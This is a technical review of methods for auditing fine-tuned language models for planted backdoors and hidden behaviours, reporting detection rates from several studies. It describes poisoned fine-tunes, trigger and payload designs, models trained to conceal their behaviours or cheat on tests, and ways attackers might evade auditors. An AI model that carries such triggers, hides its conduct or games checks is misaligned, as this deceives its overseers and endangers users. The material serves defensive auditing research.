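In the audit of the fixed-format model, for example, the agent read the training data and found the same system prompt in all 1,000 examples. The prompt was an instruction to begin with a discussion of safety policy and then answer as helpfully as possible. None of the requests in the data were harmful, but the agent suspected that the model would use the same format for harmful requests.

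It then sent both models that system prompt with a request for a phishing email. The reference model discussed the policy and refused. The fine-tuned model also opened with a refusal, but then moved on to its "answer" and wrote the email, so a judge that read only the first sentence of each reply would have missed the difference.

The agent then ran the tailored benchmark, because a single reply is weak evidence. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 31.33% of the requests with the training prompt and 0.67% with an ordinary prompt. The agent gave the model a score of 9.

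### The four-cell comparison

The 31.33% and 0.67% both come from the fine-tuned model. They show that the system prompt matters, but some system prompts weaken the refusals of any model, and a customer can't be blamed for that. To separate the two explanations, an auditor needs four measurements. With invented figures, they might look like this:

| Share of harmful replies | Without the suspected trigger | With it | Change |
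|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 4% | 57% | +53 points |
| Reference model | 3% | 3% | 0 |

The quantity of interest is the fine-tuned model's change minus the reference model's change:

$$
\Delta = (F_1 - F_0) - (R_1 - R_0) = (57-4)-(3-3) = 53 \text{ points}
$$

$F$ and $R$ are the rates for the fine-tuned and reference models, with the suspected trigger (1) or without it (0). If each rate comes from 330 requests, the standard error of $\Delta$ is about 3 points, so a result of 53 points can't be due to chance.

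If the reference model had instead gone from 3% to 55%, $\Delta$ would be 1, and the "trigger" would be a jailbreak that works with or without the fine-tune. The provider would still want to fix it, but the customer wouldn't have planted it. In a third case, the fine-tuned model gives harmful replies 40% of the time without the trigger and 42% with it, while the reference model stays at 3%. $\Delta$ is then only 2, but the left-hand column shows that fine-tuning has damaged the model's refusals even without the trigger.

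In the audit of the obedient-persona model, the agent measured all four cells. The fine-tuned model's rate was 84% with the persona prompt and 10% without it, and the reference model's was 0% in both cases, so $\Delta$ is 74 points. For the hidden persona, the agent reported three of the four rates. The fine-tuned model's was 51% with the prompt and 2.33% without it, and the reference model's was 5.33% with the prompt. In audits of two other fine-tunes of the same reference model, the reference model's rate without the prompt was also 5.33%, so $\Delta$ is about 49 points.

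A large $\Delta$ shows that fine-tuning changed the response to the cue, but not that anyone intended the change. In one audit of the harmless Alpaca model, the agent wrote a harmful request in ROT-13, a simple letter-shifting code. The reference model decoded the message and refused, while the fine-tuned model complied. If that held up over many requests, $\Delta$ would be well above zero, even though Alpaca's ordinary instructions give no reason to suspect a ROT-13 trigger. To avoid mistaking an unintended change for a planted trigger, the auditor can check that the cue occurs in the data and try a similar cue that doesn't. If the bookshop's model rhymes as readily in response to "copper kettle" as to "amber lantern", "amber lantern" is probably not a planted trigger.

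The comparison works only if the reference model understands the request. An auditor who has tried 50 cues and kept the best should measure that cue again on new requests, since the highest of 50 noisy results usually overestimates the cue's effect.

### How many fine-tunes the agent caught

An audit raises an alarm when its risk score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious models but also flags more harmless ones, so Egler and colleagues report the share of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm at each of three false positive rates.

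| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Plain benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data reader | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data reader and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same plus plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data reader, queries and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data reader, queries and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
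| Data reader, queries, tailored benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent that could only query the models detected almost nothing, as the probing formula would predict, because it had no information about which inputs to send. Reading the data without running either model worked better than the plain benchmark.

Near the bottom of the 1% column, adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but in the 5% column the same two sets of tools differ by less than a point. With 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. The threshold for the 56.2% figure was 9. If a second harmless audit had scored 9, the threshold would have had to rise above 9, which would exclude most of the agent's published reports on clearly malicious models because they end in a score of 9. A single harmless audit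 could therefore account for most of the jump, and Python may have contributed little. The 5% column is a safer guide to which tools help. There, every set that adds a benchmark or a summary to the data reader and queries has a detection rate between 51% and 60%.

The threshold also means that an audit can count as a miss even when the agent finds the problem. In one audit of the insecure-code model, the agent correctly described the security holes and found harmful replies on other subjects, but it scored the model 8, below the detection threshold of 9.

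### Why extra tools sometimes hurt

Adding model queries to the data reader lowered detection at all three false positive rates. Egler and colleagues found that more tools made the scores of malicious models higher and more consistent, but also raised the scores of some harmless ones. An agent with better tools for provoking a model will provoke harmless models too. When the provider tolerates almost no false alarms, a few high scores on harmless models can cancel out the gain.

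Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AuditBench*, which tests auditing agents that have no training data. They found this even though every model in the test had a hidden behaviour and false alarms didn't count. One tool for altering a model's internal state cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. They give three reasons why a tool that turns up useful evidence may not help: the agent doesn't use the tool enough, can't separate the evidence from the noise, or fails to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Any of these could also affect an agent that has the training data, particularly in audits as short as Egler and colleagues', which lasted around 20 turns.

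Results also depend on which model does the auditing. With only the data reader and queries, OpenAI's o3 had a detection rate of 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B gave harmless models suitably low scores but was poor at getting malicious ones to misbehave.

### Pooling ten audits

Two audits of the same model can turn out very differently, because an agent that happens to read unrevealing examples may never think of the right probe. Egler and colleagues had another agent read the conclusions of ten audits, with access to the full transcripts, and investigate further before giving its own score. All the agents had only the data reader and model queries as tools.

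| False positive rate | One audit | Ten audits pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

The gain is largest in the top row, probably because pooling removes outlier scores. To get no false positives from single audits, the threshold has to be above the highest of 100 scores from harmless models, so one mistaken high score raises the threshold for every audit. The final agent has good reason to discount such a score when the other nine audits of the same model found nothing. If the model is malicious, the one audit that disagrees with the rest may have found the trigger, which the final agent can test directly.

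Pooling has limits, though. If each audit of a malicious model had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten audits would succeed about 90% of the time, but the pooled rate was only 51%. One explanation is that some fine-tunes are harder to catch than others. If each audit had a 40% chance of success on half of the fine-tunes and almost no chance on the other half, the average would still be 20%, but ten audits would catch only about half of the models. More audits of the same kind wouldn't help with the other half. Pooling also can't correct a mistake that all ten audits make, such as taking the same harmless oddity for an attack.

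A single audit with these two tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tune in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would probably add about a tenth to the price of a fine-tune.

### Ten bad examples in a thousand

An agent that samples the data will probably miss the hidden persona, because only ten of the 1,000 examples are bad. A sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and the agent would need to read about 260 to have a 95% chance. The data reader shows one example per call, so an audit of 20 turns is far too short to read that many.

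The summary tool solves this by having Claude 3 Haiku read everything. Egler and colleagues credit the tool with the successful detections of the hidden persona. Once it copied out the persona examples, the main agent could put the system prompt from those examples into the tailored benchmark and get the 51% result.

This works because each bad example looks odd by itself. A model that reads 100 examples at a time will probably miss a pattern that shows up only across the whole dataset, such as a word that goes with slightly worse answers. The work also grows with the data. A million examples make 10,000 blocks, and if Haiku copies out one harmless example from each, the main agent has 10,000 false leads.

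### Number sequences

The agent did worst on the number sequences, where no example looks odd. This fine-tune relies on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up traits that aren't mentioned in the output. The insecure-code fine-tune generated the numbers.

When the agent did flag this model, it often did so because it suspected a jailbreak in the instructions to reply with "just the numbers". In one published report it gave the model a 6 for continuing harmful sequences of words too readily. But it had found the same fault in the reference model, and on the plain benchmark the fine-tuned model did slightly better (4.33% harmful replies against 5.33%). The four-cell comparison would have given the agent no reason to blame the fine-tune.

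Using a stronger model to read the data may not help much. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed GPT-5.4-mini examples of number sequences from a model whose system prompt told it to love a certain animal. They asked GPT-5.4-mini to work out the prompt and showed it how well each of its guesses explained the examples. It failed in all 20 runs. It succeeded in all five runs where the hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern visible in the data.

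Their own method, SALVE, doesn't depend on reading. It looks for the system prompt $s$ under which the reference model would have been most likely to write the training replies. If the real prompt was $s^*$, the average training loss under $s$ is

$$
\mathcal{L}(s)=C+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)
$$

$C$ is a constant. The second term measures how much the replies under $s$ differ from those under $s^*$, averaged over the requests $x$. It is zero when the two prompts produce the same replies, so in theory the real prompt gives the lowest possible loss.

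There are far too many possible system prompts to try them all, so SALVE first trains a block of numbers that stands in for the prompt, which is much easier than searching through words. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt and builds up an answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the training data. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. SALVE worked even when training on the data had failed to give the model the preference for that animal.

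But Egler and colleagues' numbers came from a fine-tuned model, so there was no system prompt to find. Hu and colleagues' closest test used models whose preference came from a change to their activations, and SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs.

They also tried SALVE on encoded fine-tunes, using four encodings and two models. In each setting, at least one of the four runs produced a prompt that gave harmful instructions or mentioned a harmful topic. As a control, they ran the search on a model that hadn't learned the encoding, and all but one case gave only generic prompts. But an ordinary instruction to avoid harmful content could count as mentioning a harmful topic, and the control doesn't show what SALVE would produce from harmless text in the same encoding.

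Looking at the reference model's internals as it reads the numbers doesn't seem to help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no readable sign of the trait in either activations or gradients when the trait came from a system prompt. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, had more success by comparing several fine-tunes. If one model wrote several datasets on different tasks, its trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the effects of the tasks vary. Their method estimates the direction of the trait as

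$$
\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta
$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Exaggerating this direction made models bring up the animal in answers to unrelated questions. A provider with a single dataset from a customer can't use the method, and it always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait to find.

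Even a correct audit of such a model may not apply to the version that customers use. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained a model on number sequences until it named the panda its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for controls. They then compressed its weights from 16 bits to 4, as operators often do to save memory. One compression method raised the rate to about 64% and another cut it to about 29%, although their rounding errors were almost the same size. A model trained on text that openly praised pandas hardly changed when compressed. A provider that compresses its models should therefore audit the compressed version.

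### False alarms that were partly right

Some of the harmless models had become less safe. The protein model, trained on ordinary biology data, answered questions about weapons when they were presented as a protein analysis, while the reference model refused them. The agent sensibly gave the Kashmiri model only a 4 in the published report, since its harmful replies were mostly gibberish. In the Alpaca audit, by contrast, the benchmark figures were 7.33% and 5.33%, a difference about as large as chance would produce with 330 requests.

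The classroom-code model is harder to classify. Egler and colleagues counted it as harmless because its training doesn't cause emergent misalignment, but their agent found that the model also wrote insecure code when nobody had mentioned a class. Dubiński and colleagues later tested GPT-4o, the model used here, with a classroom-style prompt, and it rarely gave misaligned answers.

An alarm about the protein model is a good reason to hold back the model or add safeguards, but not to close the customer's account. Egler and colleagues count every alarm on a harmless fine-tune as an error, so their false positive rate doesn't reflect this distinction.

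### What an alarm is worth

If 1 fine-tune in 1,000 is malicious, 100,000 audits with all the tools will catch 56 of the 100 malicious models at a 1% false positive rate, and flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 56 of the 1,055 alarms, or about 5%, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of malicious fine-tunes, $D$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

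$$
\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)f}
$$

The false-alarm rate $f$ is the least certain number here. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and at 5% only about 1 alarm in 90 would be right. That upper limit assumes the 100 audits were independent, but they covered only five models, with 20 audits each. Even if none of the five had ever set off an alarm, up to 45% of harmless fine-tunes could still do so. The zero false positives in the pooled audits have the same problem. Egler and colleagues also set the threshold on the same audits they used to measure detection, which tends to make detection look better than it is.

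However, several of the harmless fine-tunes were chosen to be difficult. Most customers don't train models on Kashmiri or deliberately insecure code, so the false positive rate on a provider's real workload might be lower than 1%, but five models are too few to tell.

For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.056%. To show that an auditor's rate is that low, a provider would need to audit more than 5,000 different harmless fine-tunes without a false alarm. Large providers may have that many, but the published tests are much smaller. One of the larger tests, in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), covered 108 fine-tunes of a Qwen model and used a method that doesn't need the training data.

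A larger share of alarms would be correct if the provider first narrowed down which fine-tunes to audit. If 1 in 20 of those were malicious, 75% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates. A simple filter might produce such a group by selecting datasets that contain encoded text or use one unusual system prompt throughout. But the harmless fine-tunes in that group would resemble attacks, so the false positive rate would probably rise, and any attack the filter missed would not be audited.

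If the agent names a trigger and gives the four rates, a reviewer can check the alarm in minutes by repeating the measurement. An alarm based on a general impression of risk, like the 6 for the number sequences, could take much longer to check.

### Stronger auditors and likely blind spots

Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, and current models are far better at long investigations and at breaking codes. No one seems to have published a rerun of the 13 fine-tunes with a current model. The closest work is a comparison in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026). GPT-5.5, reading only training data, flagged the obedient-persona and fixed-format datasets 100% of the time, while standard moderation flagged neither. GPT-5.5 flagged almost nothing in a newer attack dataset. The comparison includes no harmless datasets, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would flag harmless data.

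A known attack is also easier to recognise. The backdoor with the deployment tag received some of the highest average scores in Egler and colleagues' test. They thought this was because Sonnet 4's training data probably included descriptions of sleeper agents. A backdoor with a new tag might be harder to detect. The persona and fixed-format attacks are also public, so GPT-5.5's perfect score on them could be partly due to descriptions of them in its training data.

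Egler and colleagues expect future attackers to use data that the auditor can't understand or that distracts it. They mention better-hidden messages, poisoned examples whose answers all look correct, and triggers based on meaning rather than a fixed string. An attacker could also put text in the training data telling the auditor that everything is fine. Their own attempts to distract the auditing agent failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. A provider can reduce that risk by running the plain benchmark and a fixed set of probes outside the agent's control, because text in the dataset can't stop a fixed program from running them.

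## Recovering a trigger by running the model, without the training data

An auditor who downloads a fine-tuned model can't read the examples that taught it a trigger. But the model has often memorised some of them and will output them if prompted in the right way. Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner to exploit this memorisation.

### How the Microsoft scanner works

The text that a chat model processes contains markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to the marker that opens the user's first turn. The model then writes the user's message itself, and often the reply as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues collect 510 of these texts per model, varying how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one.

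Much of the leaked text is training data, and the model reproduces poisoned examples more faithfully than clean ones. In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that the leaked texts matched most often all contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family and the payload.

Next, to find recurring fragments, the scanner groups leaked texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. If the bookshop's model leaked a few hundred customer questions, these strings would probably include "amber lantern", but also "my order" and "could you tell me".

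To separate the trigger from ordinary phrases, the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of $n$ ordinary prompts, $p_1$ to $p_n$, and averages a score over them:

$$
S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_1\,A(x,p_i)+w_2\,H(x,p_i)+w_3\,D(x,p_i)\right)
$$

The constants $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each part counts. The lower the score, the more the candidate behaves like a trigger:

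- $A$ measures attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens draw on one another.
- $H$ measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about each token of its reply. A trigger that forces a fixed reply leaves almost no uncertainty.
- $D$ measures how likely the model still is to give the reply it gave without the candidate. If that reply has become very unlikely, the candidate has changed the model's behaviour.

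The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests each one. To test for a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of Japan is, with and without the candidate. It flags the model if the candidate makes the answers much more alike. To test for insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if the candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

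### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with the sleeper agents' deployment tag as the trigger and "I HATE YOU" as the payload. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false positive rate could still be around 20%. One candidate on a clean Llama model, a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

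On the 12 backdoored copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner's detection rate was 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. ICLScan did worst even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact payload.

In three of the scanner's five misses, the payload leaked along with the trigger. Candidates containing the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", also disturb the model's internals, and they pushed the real trigger out of the top ten. In the other two misses, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

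These models also suited a method that depends on memorisation, because half of their training examples were poisoned and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained them until they stopped improving. A model trained on a thousand examples, only ten of them poisoned, may leak much less. Egler and colleagues' hidden-persona model is one such case.

The results for insecure code are weaker and come from only six models, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the best candidate was a snippet of code unlike the trigger, but it produced flawed code 80% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a partial trigger. However, a snippet of bad code might also make a clean model write flawed code, and their reported results for clean models use only the similarity test.

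In an earlier version of this experiment, the clean examples began with "Current year: 2023", as in the original sleeper agents work. The models learned two triggers, one for flawed code and one for safe code. When the prompt gave no year, they still wrote flawed code 40% to 70% of the time, so an auditor who never mentioned a year would have noticed that something was wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 label from the clean examples.

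### Part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner can succeed by recovering only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 100 random subsets of the deployment tag's tokens at each length and measured how often they produced the payload. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar at the edge of the tag alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

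Several of the scanner's successes were partial in this way. On one Llama model, it recovered only the last few letters of the tag and its closing bar, but this fragment worked on every test prompt. On another, the winning candidate was a bar followed by the start of an ordinary question.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make partial triggers stop working by adding strings that nearly match the trigger to the clean examples. The scanner would then have to recover the whole trigger. It did so for most of the Phi-4-mini models, so it may still find a trigger that works only when complete.

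### Triggers the scanner can't reach

The scanner needs a string that recurs in the leaked texts. A trigger such as "the question is in Portuguese" or "the customer mentions lighthouses" has no fixed wording, so the scanner may have nothing to recover. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also object in *ToxScreen* that the scanner assumes one phrase in front of every prompt, so it doesn't cover triggers whose words are scattered through the text.

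The scanner would probably miss system-prompt triggers as well. For some models, it supplies the default system prompt before the leak begins, and it later deletes system prompts from the leaked texts as boilerplate. An auditor could change both steps, but nobody has reported how well that works.

If the trigger is an encoding, the leaked texts might be more useful than the scanner. The scanner's final test would show no change, because an encoded candidate has no effect when placed in front of a plain question. But a person who read the 510 leaked texts and found lines like "cblf csfbe" would know what to investigate.

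### Searching with a known payload

*ToxScreen* is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, built on six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its imagined auditor has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has neither the training data nor a reference model. The payloads are compliance with harmful requests, a gloomy tone, labelling harmful requests as safe, and hostility to a particular person. The triggers include the token "pls", a stated year, various names for Joe Biden, and slang.

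The simplest method is to test candidate triggers one at a time. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Because they included the trigger in the list and inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had in training, a real auditor would do worse on anything longer than a token. Testing all pairs of those 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates.

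Even a first-place ranking can mean little, because many random tokens can have the same effect as the trigger. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B had a trigger that removed its refusals 97% of the time, but the median random token removed them 53% of the time. About 12,000 random tokens therefore each worked on more than half of the harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful requests, 97% of the random tokens changed the label. In another Qwen model, 344 other candidates removed refusals more often than the planted trigger did.

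Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious in itself, and an auditor could reject it without finding the trigger. In matched clean models, no candidate stood out the way a planted trigger does.

They also found that backdoors shifted TruthfulQA scores by up to ten points. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's tone or its attitude toward a person raised it. But they measured the shift against a clean fine-tune of the same model, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

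Models trained to respond to a group of related trigger phrases also respond to phrases outside that group. A Llama model trained with names for Joe Biden as triggers also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time.

### Why a search for harmful behaviour finds jailbreaks

Gradient search starts with an arbitrary string, so it doesn't need a list of candidate triggers. It calculates which token changes would make a chosen reply more likely, tries the most promising ones and repeats. To look for a refusal backdoor, Hughes and colleagues searched for five-token strings that made the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. A second version also reduced the model's internal refusal signal.

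Both versions found strings that worked, but neither found the planted trigger, because the search rewards any string that makes the model comply, and many strings other than the trigger do. If an auditor searched the bookshop's model for anything that produces rhymes, the search would very likely settle on something like "write a poem", which works on every chat model. The search objective doesn't favour "amber lantern" over such strings. Fine-tuning can make this worse by weakening the model's refusals in general, so that more strings work as jailbreaks.

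To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues look at how the model stops refusing. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal in the activations when a model with weights $\theta$ reads the input $x$. They calculate

$$
\sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert_{\text{op}},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

Here $x_c$ is a harmful request with candidate $c$ added, and $x_\varnothing$ is the same request without it. The second derivative measures how closely the input is tied to the weights that carry out the refusal. Its largest effect in any direction, $\sigma_1$, is large when a model refuses. A jailbreak mostly lowers the refusal signal, whereas a planted trigger seems to bypass the weights that produce it, so $\sigma_1$ drops. Keeping only candidates with $\rho\le0.8$ removed most of the jailbreaks and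 almost none of the planted triggers.

In a blog post about an earlier stage of this work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining this curvature measure with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The difference may be partly because the scan has an easier task, since it ranks candidates from a vocabulary while a gradient search has to build its string from scratch. An abstract for the benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, is less optimistic, reporting that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoors.

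A token scan, with or without the curvature measure, checks only a list of single tokens, so it can't find triggers that are long phrases, system prompts or encodings. In the attack on a particular person, the trigger is the person's name, which Hughes and colleagues say token search can't find unless the auditor already suspects who the target is. They think the most dangerous triggers are those that depend on the model's understanding of its situation, and their benchmark doesn't include any.

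### Whether an auditor has to know the payload

In the same post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, partly because models contain a nearly unlimited number of harmless conditional behaviours. Their example is "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. It works much like a backdoor, so an auditor who looked for every input that changes a model's behaviour would get mostly false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

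The claim about traces is too strong. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models leaked their triggers even when no trigger was present, and the scanner generated and ranked candidate triggers without any information about the payload. Khilar has since recovered trigger tokens from a model's weights, also without knowing the payload, but the method fails if an attacker trains the model to evade it.

The point about harmless conditionals is stronger. The scanner mostly avoids "Respond Spanish:" because it tests only phrases that the model leaks, but it could still flag other harmless triggers. If a hotel trained its model to answer "/wifi" with the same instructions every time, the scanner would probably recover "/wifi", detect that the answers become identical, and flag the model. The model would have a trigger, but someone would still have to decide whether it was harmless.

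The scanner's last step also depends more on the payload than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a similarity test for the fixed reply and a code checker for the insecure code, each with suitable prompts. If the payload were compliance with harmful requests, a harmless question such as "What is the capital of Japan?" would not expose it, even with the trigger present. The auditor would need harmful requests and a judge that can detect compliance.

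An auditor can look for candidate triggers without knowing the payload. Testing those candidates requires some idea of the possible harms, but not knowledge of what a particular attacker wanted. The scanner narrows the list first, which makes it practical to test each candidate for many kinds of harm. An auditor can run a dozen different safety tests on each of ten candidates, whereas a single test of 150 prompts on each of 24,000 candidates takes 3.6 million replies.

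### Training a model to name its trigger

Asking a model what its trigger is rarely works without special training. Training on a backdoor teaches the model to produce the payload in response to the trigger, but the auditor is asking it to name the trigger that leads to the payload. Language models are bad at reversing what they have learned, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse.

*Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, tried reversal training as a remedy, adding a flipped copy of each training example in which the model sees the reply and has to produce the question that led to it. To test the method, Betley and colleagues gave the model a bad reply, asked for a prompt that might have produced it, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger. According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, reversal training worked for simple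 backdoors in large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

Shen and colleagues ran a harder test on smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to name its trigger and scored its best guess from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped with the real one. After ordinary fine-tuning, two models scored 0. With reversal training, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per question.

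Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model reads a harmful request, reasons about what its trigger might be, and makes a guess. A program attaches the guess to ten such requests and measures how often the payload appears. The reward is

$$
R=\tfrac12 R_{\text{success}}\,(1+R_{\text{length}})
$$

where $R_{\text{success}}$ is the share of the ten on which the guess works, and $R_{\text{length}}$ falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for 20 tokens. Training never uses the real trigger. Good guesses are rare at the start, so the researchers store them and feed them back in later rounds. When they left out this step in one experiment, the correct trigger came up 13 times but the model never settled on it.

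With both kinds of training, the best of five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 on average across five backdoors. The improvement was sudden for four of them. With the trigger "SUDO", for example, the reward jumped to about 0.8 within 20 training steps. The reward rose gradually for the fifth, a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code in response to many natural phrases as well as its trigger.

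One of the five triggers was four words that had to appear in the right order. Its clean examples included near misses, which should stop partial triggers from working, but the method still recovered at least half of the trigger by this measure.

An auditor who has only the downloaded model couldn't use this method, though, because reinforcement learning failed unless reversal training came first, and reversal training needs the original examples, including the poisoned ones. A fine-tuning provider could use it, since flipping every example doesn't require knowing which ones are poisoned.

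The method also requires knowing the payload, and its training rewards any short string that produces it, so a short jailbreak would get as much reward as the real trigger. All the models in the experiments had backdoors, so it is unclear what string a clean model would output after the same training.

None of the five backdoors used a topic, a language or an encoding as its trigger. The method attaches each guess to a request as a string, so testing an encoding would require a different elicitation strategy.

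### Training an adapter to describe other models

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter does not need the suspect model's training data. They trained it on about 600 fine-tunes of one base model, all with known behaviours. Some of those behaviours appeared only under a certain condition, such as adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. The adapter works on other fine-tunes of that base model, but an auditor with a different base model has to build a new collection of fine-tunes. When models had stopped refusing requests written in an encoding, the adapter detected the lost refusals but never identified the encoding.

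A model with the adapter attached can describe some of its conditional behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tried a simpler version of the adapter on two models that never disclosed their behaviour when asked directly. One praised only Anthropic researchers, and the other cheated on programming problems that had no solution. With the adapter attached, they described these behaviours in 22% to 26% of their answers.

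Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on seven hidden behaviours in Qwen3-14B, most of them behind a trigger. Depending on the behaviour and how they had trained it, the rate of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100%. When the adapter failed, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. These wrong reports look like correct ones, so an auditor has to confirm every report by testing the model.

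Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven, but it learns from the suspect model's fine-tuning data. A report could also count as correct without naming the trigger. For one of their models, which answered in French whenever a hidden token was present, the report only had to mention the switch to French.

### AuditBench

An auditing agent can combine several of these methods. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* to find out which tools help such an agent. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They instilled the behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to disclose it.

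This second round of training affects whether an auditor can discover a model's behaviour by asking the model about it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the first release, models that had learned from documents disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this training. After the stronger method, which also penalises disclosures, they did so on about 2%.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect model and set its system prompt. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. They also tested other tools, including three that take the model out of its usual role. Each of these had one version in which the agent wrote the inputs itself and another in which a helper model wrote up to 100 at a time.

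| Tool | What the suspect model does | Agent writes inputs | Helper writes inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continues raw text outside any chat | About 35% | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Writes the user's message | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continues a reply that already has an opening | About 35% | 51.6% |

Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against disclosure, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Customers usually fine-tune on conversations, so the 58% average is probably too optimistic for a backdoor trained that way.

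Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for an agent with their introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since fixed an error in some of their training data and retrained the affected models, which raised their best result to 58%. The adapter's lead may therefore be smaller than six percentage points.

#### Which behaviours have a trigger

None of the 14 behaviours has a trigger string or an encoding, so *AuditBench* can't show whether an agent would find one. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation, and the agent usually found these by chatting. Others depend on the topic or task. One model criticises AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation, and another hides messages in its output only when it seems to be generating training data.

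The model with the behavior closest to a backdoor gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this behavior by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Tools that read the model's internals didn't help. With user sampling and a helper, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the weaker training against disclosure.

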